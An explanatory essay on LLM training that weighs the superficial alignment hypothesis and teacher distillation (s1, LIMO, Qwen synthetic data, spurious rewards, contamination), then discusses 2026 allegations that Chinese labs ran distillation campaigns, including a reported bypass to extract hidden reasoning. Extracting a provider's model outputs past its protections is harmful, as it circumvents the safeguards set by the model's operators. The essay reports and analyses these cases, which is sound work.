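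Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how much of post-training a change to a single layer could reproduce. In its last step, a language model multiplies a vector h, its internal summary of the text so far, by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. The researchers froze the rest of a Llama 2 base model and trained an additional matrix ΔW, so that the scores became

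(W + ΔW)h

They chose ΔW to bring the model's token probabilities as close as possible to those of Llama 2 Chat, the version Meta had post-trained. The new matrix can make some words more likely than others, but it can't change how the model combines earlier words into h.

| Model | School mathematics (%) | Truthful and informative answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 3.7 | 34 |
| Same model with a new output layer | 14.0 | 66 |
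| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0 | 68 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 6.6 | 23 |
| Same model with a new output layer | 22.6 | 55 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 32.4 | 71 |

The new layer also removed all measured toxic and unsafe answers, as full post-training did. In mathematics it recovered 58% of the gain on average. One problem was to find the total price of pastries costing $204, $160 and $330. The model with the new layer set out the three costs step by step, like the chat model, but gave the total as $894 instead of $694.

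Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is not merely superficial, because the rest of the gain depends on reasoning and on combining information across the text. This is convincing about where in the network the changes happen, but the deeper changes need not have added anything new. The 13-parameter updates of Morris and colleagues also acted on deeper layers, but were far too small to store many facts. A change can also be superficial in this sense and still be large, since the output matrix of the 7B model has about 131 million entries.

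A stronger teacher is an unlikely source of the gain, because Meta relied largely on human-written answers and human preferences to train Llama 2 Chat.

### High scores from about a thousand traces

Two papers from early 2025 extended LIMA's argument to competition mathematics. Both trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with SFT alone. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) used 1,000 examples, and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) used 817.

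| | s1 | LIMO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the solutions | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | R1, a 32B model distilled from R1, versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and people |
| AIME 2024, before and after | 26.7 → 50.0 | 16.5 → 57.1 |
| MATH-500, before and after | 84.0 → 92.6 | 79.4 → 94.8 |

The two starting scores differ for the same model because the teams tested it differently. On AIME 2024, s1 scored the model's most likely answer to each problem, while LIMO averaged the scores over 16 sampled answers.

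Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already exposed the model to a lot of reasoning, and that their fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. They compare this to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Ye and colleagues propose a version of the hypothesis for reasoning, in which a model with enough knowledge from pretraining needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use that knowledge.

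People wrote LIMA's answers, whereas a reasoning model wrote every trace in s1 and several such models contributed to LIMO. Both s1 and LIMO also used models to select questions. s1 discarded any question that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered correctly, and LIMO kept problems on which even R1 and similar models often failed. The examples were therefore mostly problems the student did not usually solve, which leaves more room for transfer than a random selection would.

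In s1, the choice of examples made a large difference. The student scored 36.7 on AIME 2024 after training on 1,000 of Gemini's traces chosen at random. It scored 26.7, the same as before training, when the 1,000 traces were spread evenly over subjects but not selected for difficulty. Training on long traces was therefore not enough by itself to activate the ability. Using all 59,000 traces brought the score to 53.3, only one more problem solved than with the selected 1,000.

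Ye and colleagues' comparisons are more direct evidence that the teacher matters. Fine-tuning the same student on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions from the NuminaMath dataset lowered its AIME 2024 score from 16.5 to 6.5, while fine-tuning it on 114,000 traces from R1 raised the score to 50.2. In another run, the student trained on 500 older AIME problems with solutions written only by R1 and scored 51.5, most of the way to LIMO's 57.1. The problems also differed between these sets, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of who wrote the solutions.

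For a later version, s1.1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with R1's and reported that the model improved. This suggests that the choice of teacher mattered even with only 1,000 examples. But neither team fine-tuned the student on its own best solutions to the same problems, which would have shown how much of the gain was possible without a stronger teacher.

Muennighoff and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem from the untrained student and took the most common one, but this still scored below s1. Such a vote is a poor test of what the student could already do. If the student found the right answer in 10% of its attempts, 64 attempts would almost always include that answer, but a more frequent wrong answer could still win the vote.

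Ye and colleagues also trained an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the 817 examples. It scored 10.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1 for the newer model. They attribute the difference to the newer model's better pretraining. The comparison shows that the traces alone were not sufficient, but both models had been through post-training, and the newer one had been trained on a lot of model-written text.

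### Model-written text in the base model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, describe how such text entered the Qwen group's mathematical base models:

1. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a post-trained general model, extracted questions and answers from existing mathematical material and wrote new ones. These went into a corpus of 700 billion tokens.
2. The group trained the Qwen2-Math base models on this corpus, then post-trained them with SFT and reinforcement learning.
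3. The largest resulting model, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, wrote more questions and answers for a second corpus of over a trillion tokens.
4. The group trained the Qwen2.5-Math base models on the second corpus.

Reinforcement learning in the second step could have taught the 72B model a useful method. The model could then have used the method in the solutions it wrote in the third step, and the 7B base model could have learned it from those solutions in the fourth. If researchers later found the method in the 7B base model by repeated sampling, they would classify its use after post-training as elicitation. A method described as "already in the base model" can therefore have come from a teacher, which may have learned it in post-training.

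The report does not isolate the effect of the synthetic text. The 72B base model scored 66.8 on MATH, 5.3 points more than its predecessor, but the group had also collected more web pages and books and started from a better general model. The gain also excludes any contribution from the model-written text already in the first corpus.

The problem affects much of the evidence on elicitation. Yue and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both used Qwen2.5-Math models to study whether reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model. The finding that ten worked solutions brought a base model close to the performance of full post-training also came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

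The same concern applies to s1 and LIMO, which were both fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) names Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct as sources of synthetic pretraining text. After pretraining, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also went through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that training on this text still counts as pretraining, whoever wrote it. That reasonably defends a claim about the stages of one model's training. But it doesn't support the broader idea that predicting ordinary text is enough to produce the ability, because some of the training text exists only because another model was post-trained.

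Model-written text can also enter a base model's training data by accident. In the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic data to the pretraining of R1's base model. But it acknowledges that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. As with Olmo 3 RL-Zero, reinforcement learning on this base model may have built on a teacher's text.

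### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning could improve a Qwen model even when the rewards had nothing to do with the answers. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. The rewards that worked for Qwen often produced no gain in Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

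Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training can only have changed how the model used what it already had. Shao and colleagues single out a habit they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a short program as part of its working without running it. The share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training with uninformative rewards.

They attribute this to a bias in GRPO, which limits, or clips, the change in a token's probability during an update, often to 20% of its previous value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with two tokens. Between the limits, random rewards push a probability up as often as down, so the pushes cancel out. Clipping leaves a net push upwards below the lower limit and a net push downwards above the upper limit.

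For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly balance. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability cannot exceed 1, so only the upward push can occur, and training strengthens what the model already tends to write.

The source of Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write code is unclear. The Qwen group trained Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct to use a Python interpreter, but not the earlier Qwen2-Math-Instruct, which generated some of Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining text. The tendency may therefore come from code in the corpus rather than from a teacher. Either way, a rise in a Qwen model's score is weak evidence for a new reinforcement learning method unless the method also works on other models.

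### Memorized test problems

Wu and colleagues propose instead that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave several models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often each model wrote the rest exactly. The table shows the percentages.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
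| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, while Llama did so for 2.4%. A model is very unlikely to guess the missing part of a problem word for word, so the evidence that MATH-500 is contaminated is very strong.

To test rewards on problems whose answers the model had not memorized, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions of five and ten steps. Rewarding correct answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, until it surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave unstable results with little or no gain, and rewarding wrong answers made the model much worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had only helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers.

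The arithmetic test does not fully exclude Shao and colleagues' explanation. A habit of writing code may help a model organize a word problem but do little for a long calculation when nothing runs the code. Wu and colleagues also found that the usual chat format lowered the Qwen base models' scores considerably. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only restored the score Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reach without that format, so part of the improvement came from neither reasoning nor memory.

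Later studies have not settled the question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that random rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) argues that random rewards can help even without contamination. One version of this argument is that a stronger model starts with more correct answers and loses less when rewards are wrong.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested two checkpoints of OLMo 2 with the same architecture and size on the same answers and random rewards. One gained more than the other on average. Both had the same number of wrongly rewarded answers, so that number can't explain the difference. The difference must depend on what each checkpoint had learned before.

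*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, treats the question as open and notes that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

The two main explanations have different consequences for the superficial alignment hypothesis. If training strengthened a useful habit, the result is a clear case of elicitation. If it helped the model recall test answers, the score rose without any gain in mathematical ability, and the result is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

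Contamination also makes LIMO's score of 94.8 on MATH-500 hard to interpret. GAIR-NLP, the group behind LIMO, reported a score of 44.6 on AIME 2025. The AIME score is better evidence because the competition took place after Qwen2.5's release, so memorized problems are unlikely to account for most of it.

### Traces that prepare a model for reinforcement learning

A gain that appears entirely during reinforcement learning may still depend on a teacher's earlier traces. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

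Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing attempts, while Llama rarely did. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small set of solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show these habits. After the same reinforcement learning as Qwen, Llama matched or exceeded it. Solutions with wrong answers worked about as well if they showed the habits, so Llama had not simply learned correct answers from Claude.

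The same reinforcement learning achieved much less without Claude's solutions. A table of gains by training stage would still list most of the improvement under reinforcement learning. The experiment doesn't show whether the habits were new to Llama, or whether Llama could already produce them but did so too rarely for reinforcement learning to reward them often enough.

Gandhi and colleagues got a similar improvement by continuing Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages rich in these habits. This suggests that a model can pick up the habits from sources other than a stronger model's solutions, although a Qwen model had selected and rewritten the pages.

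### Experiments that control every stage

Researchers can avoid many of these uncertainties by training small models from scratch on artificial tasks, because they know all the data each model was trained on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used problems built from explicit elementary operations and varied the data in each stage separately. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar problems.

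As with Olmo 3, comparing the finished model with its base model would leave out this gain, because the base model has already gone through mid-training.

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses a design that could address this directly. A program, rather than a language model, produces nearly 800,000 worked solutions to reasoning puzzles. The researchers vary whether the model sees them in a separate mid-training stage or mixed into pretraining or reinforcement learning. The source of the solutions stays the same, so any difference between runs comes from when and how often the model sees them.

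*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The researchers pretrained them on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning traces, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted final performance well. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster during reinforcement learning.

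This supports a moderate version of the hypothesis, in which pretraining largely determines how much a model can gain later. It does not show that the later stages only bring out existing abilities, since a better pretrained model would also be more likely to find new solutions by searching. All the models in this sequence learned from synthetic traces before reinforcement learning. Repeating the experiment without those traces would show how much of the link between pretraining and later gains depends on them.

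## Undisclosed teachers and the dispute over their share in current models

In the experiments above, researchers knew which teacher model had written the training data and could often replace that model. Many developers of leading models don't publish their training data, so an outsider can't repeat the training without the teacher and may not know whether there was one. The remaining evidence is indirect, mainly the text that the finished model writes and the records of the company whose model may have been the teacher.

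### Models that give another model's name

A model's claim to be another company's product doesn't necessarily mean it was distilled from that product. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, sometimes answers that it is Anthropic's Claude when asked in English what it is, and people often take such answers as a sign of careless distillation. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese, which by the same reasoning would mean that Anthropic trained Claude on DeepSeek's answers.

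An experiment from July 2026 tested how much training it takes to change the name a model gives. The researchers collected several teachers' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, dropped every example that named a model or an AI company, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. For comparison, they fine-tuned models on human answers. They then asked each model 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

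After the base version of Olmo 3 32B was trained on the human answers, 2.8% of its replies identified it as Claude. After it was trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, 52.8% did. The share identifying it as GPT was 45.5% after training on the human answers and 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's. Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect on the name given in its replies.

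The model had probably learned in pretraining to associate Claude's writing style with the name Claude. When the researchers had the Sonnet answers rewritten in crude "caveman" English, the effect almost disappeared in two of the three models they tested, which indicates that those two had picked up the name from the style of the answers.

These figures give a rough estimate of how strongly a single reply indicates which teacher was used. This base model is about 19 times as likely to claim to be Claude after training on Sonnet 4's answers as after training on human ones (52.8/2.8). It is only about 1.5 times as likely to claim to be GPT after training on GPT-4o's answers (70.5/45.5), because it often makes that claim after training on human answers too. Olmo 3's pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times. Nobody outside the company can calculate these ratios for a model whose pretraining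 data is unpublished.

A developer can also train its model to name itself correctly, so a correct answer doesn't rule out an undisclosed teacher. In the July experiment, several models that had already been post-trained hardly changed the name they gave.

Even a reliable sign of Claude's influence on a model would be weak evidence about the model's abilities. After training on Sonnet 4's answers, a large Qwen model claimed to be Claude in 40.3% of its replies, compared with 4.0% after training on the human answers. The Sonnet-trained model still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China every time the researchers asked, while Sonnet 4 described the island's status as contested. The experiment was small, with one training run per condition, and the researchers did not test whether the students had gained any skill from the teacher.

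### Tracing sentences to a candidate teacher

More systematic methods compare a student's writing with that of several possible teachers. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) tried this on students distilled for summarizing, answering questions and following instructions. Shared words and phrases did not reliably identify the teacher. Grammatical patterns, meaning sequences of parts of speech such as determiner, adjective, noun, worked better. These patterns stay the same when the topic and vocabulary change, and the students tended to favour their teacher's.

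The method chooses from a fixed list of candidates, so its best match will be wrong if the real teacher is not on the list. A student may also have learned from an open model that had itself learned from Claude. The student's sentences could then resemble Claude's even though its developer never used Claude, and a match would not distinguish this from direct distillation.

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) estimates the origin of each sentence in a distilled student's reasoning by comparing the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled student assign to it in the same context. If the distilled student writes "Let me test this on a smaller case", and that sentence is likely under both the teacher and the distilled student but very unlikely under the original student, it probably came from the teacher. If it is likely under all three, the student could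 have written it before distillation. The study found sentences of teacher origin even in answers to new problems, and their presence was correlated with the student's performance.

This method comes closer to answering the question of credit because it uses the original student as a baseline. But it requires access to that student and to the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher did not write. Outsiders often have neither when a developer hides its teacher, so the method is most useful for studying distillation that a developer has already disclosed.

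The proportion of sentences that come from a teacher also doesn't measure how much of the student's ability came from the teacher. Suppose a ten-sentence proof contains nine routine steps and one substitution that the student learned from its teacher. Only 10% of the sentences come from the teacher, but the proof fails without the substitution. Conversely, a detector would have found the teacher's influence throughout the answers of Li and colleagues' student, which picked up words such as "wait" from damaged traces but didn't get better at mathematics.

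### Allegations from American companies and agencies

Companies that sell access to leading models have a different kind of evidence because they can see the requests. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers without permission to train their own models. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), it extended the accusation to seven Chinese developers. The table gives the minimum number of exchanges (requests and Claude's replies) that Anthropic attributed to each company.

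| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |

There is no count for the seventh company, SenseTime. In the September report, Anthropic also claims that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning traces into SFT data and used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If this is correct, the Qwen3.6 model that Wu and colleagues used for CL-bench may have learned from Claude before they gave it any of their own teachers.

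OpenAI similarly accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on abilities that American companies had developed, in a February letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI also said Chinese developers were moving from collecting reasoning traces to longer procedures that combine synthetic data, data cleaning and a form of preference training. If so, the teacher could influence the student model at several stages.

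On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests over the two busiest days but did not disclose how many succeeded or which models they targeted, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

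On 8 September, between these disclosures, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the strongest claim about the size of the effect. In a joint advisory, they named six Chinese companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as CyberScoop quotes them. MeriTalk reports that the agencies estimated the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

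In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash released on 17 October. The report cites unnamed people with direct knowledge. According to NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*, none of the three companies immediately responded to questions. Astra had come out only in early September, so if the report is right, the labs probably used Astra's answers late, in the post-training of models that already existed.

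### What the number of exchanges leaves out

Providers' logs are good evidence that requests arrived, but weaker evidence of who sent them. They can't establish how much a student model learned, because providers can see the answers their model gives but not the training, which takes place elsewhere.

Many of the exchanges were probably never training examples. Anthropic says that most of the roughly 3 million it attributed to Zhipu over ten days were used to clean material collected earlier. Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of some answers. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers its replies and kept some of the exchanges for training. A reply on a Moonshot service that claims to be from Claude might therefore really be from Claude, which complicates the use of such names as evidence.

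According to the same report, Alibaba used Claude to develop infrastructure, reinforcement learning environments and ideas for model architecture. A count of training answers would not include this alleged help, which can raise a student model's score even if the student is never trained on text Claude wrote.

The size of a dataset is also a poor guide to its effect. In s1, training on 1,000 selected traces worked nearly as well as training on all 59,000. Li and colleagues' student improved greatly at competition mathematics after training on 17,000 traces, which is about the number of requests OpenAI counted over two days. Kimi K3 would presumably gain much less from that many traces, because it is already a strong reasoning model.

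Billions of tokens would be a small addition to pretraining but a large SFT dataset. For example, six billion tokens are about 0.1% of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3 7B, and are enough for 600,000 traces of 10,000 tokens each.

Anthropic claimed in February that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, but it published no scores to support this. The September report says that in Anthropic's own research, distillation produced a significant improvement with fewer exchanges than the companies had collected. It also says that a distilled model can become more capable in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. This is plausible, since Sun and colleagues' student model improved at programming after distillation on mathematics questions alone. But the report doesn't name the student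 models or give their scores before and after distillation, so outsiders can't judge the size of the effect.

The accusers also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and it argued in the February report that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is. This interest is a reason to want the missing measurements, though it doesn't justify dismissing Anthropic's logs, which only the company and its partners can examine.

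### China's reply and the documented practice

China has called the US allegations "unfounded accusations" and describes distillation as common throughout the industry, according to Financial Express. It also accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports, and OpenAI's president said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models.

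There is good evidence that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge about its scale or the lack of permission. It also doesn't settle how much of a model's improvement comes from the teacher, since even a common technique could supply most of it.

The best public evidence of the practice comes from Chinese documents. The Straits Times, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, carried a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other records in November 2026. Three of the papers describe particular uses of American models:

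- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B further.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a smaller model to coordinate AI agents on programming problems.

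These cases are stronger evidence than an anonymous source or a model's output about its own name, because the researchers themselves identified the teacher. They show that the practice had spread from universities to companies. But the named teachers were older models, and the papers don't show what went into the main commercial releases of 2026. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

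The same article reports a disagreement about the size of the effect, though neither side gave a figure. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Lambert's argument for a smaller share

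Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training for the Olmo models, made the most detailed case that distillation has a limited effect in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026). He writes that developers use a stronger model's traces mainly to start a new kind of behaviour, in SFT or mid-training. He thinks this is most useful when a model enters an unfamiliar field, such as the physics tested by CritPt, a benchmark on which American models are far ahead.

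After that first round, developers generate more data, filter it, fine-tune the model again and then run extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert argues that SFT once supplied a much larger part of the total improvement, and that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows. He also doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest models as graders during reinforcement learning, because he thinks these models cost too much and their grades are too unreliable to bring a large gain.

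Anthropic had reported in February that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. Lambert replied that the numbers were very small, which fits the 150,000 exchanges in that report. The September report, published after his article, describes Zhipu and Xiaomi using Claude as a grader too, but it doesn't show how much the grades improved either company's models.

He also considers it unlikely that Claude Fable 5 contributed much to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, because Fable 5 appeared too late. Anthropic's September report gives this limited support, since the campaigns it describes mostly targeted the less capable Opus models.

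Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, as Guha and colleagues also found. A developer may therefore gain as much from an open model as from Claude or GPT. But Anthropic says that when it released a new model in February's reporting period, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently expected the newer model to be a better teacher, but the switch does not show how much it gained.

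One of Lambert's supporting arguments is doubtful. He thinks that models call themselves Claude because they learned from Claude's reasoning traces, and that data without the reasoning would probably not have this effect. But in the July experiment, ordinary answers to everyday questions were enough to produce it.

The larger problem is that Lambert divides the gain by training stage. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that a model with better SFT can solve more of the problems it meets in reinforcement learning and so learns from harder ones. Part of the later gain would then depend on the teacher. Gandhi and colleagues' experiment with Claude's solutions fits this argument, but the shrinking differences between students in AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 count against it. Either pattern could hold for a model as large as Kimi K3, and Lambert gives no measured share that would help decide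 between them.

### The comparison nobody has published

Suppose a model scores 20 before post-training, 40 after SFT on Claude's traces and 80 after reinforcement learning. SFT accounts for a third of the 60-point gain. Suppose the developer then repeats the training, replacing Claude's traces with the best data it can produce itself. If the model still reaches 78, the traces added 2 points. If reinforcement learning makes little progress and the model only reaches 50, they added 30. The original scores are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to judge whether Lambert or the US agencies are closer to the truth.

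Neither side has published such a run for any of the disputed models. The Chinese developers are best placed to do it because they have the training data. Anthropic and OpenAI could approximate it by training an open base model with and without a comparable number of their own models' traces. If a model learned from several teachers, its developer would also have to decide which teachers' traces to remove, since the remaining traces might contain the same method.

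Restrictions on access may provide a rough substitute. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios predicted in a memo that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as companies got better at preventing distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In October, Anthropic said that new measures had cut the data collected from Claude by about 90% to 99%, according to NDTV. If distillation is the main source of Chinese progress, that progress should slow once the data runs out.

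Even a slowdown would be hard to interpret, because it could have other causes, such as a shortage of chips. Continued progress would also be ambiguous, because developers still have the traces they collected earlier and can learn from open models. If The Information's report is correct, at least two developers had already turned to Astra.
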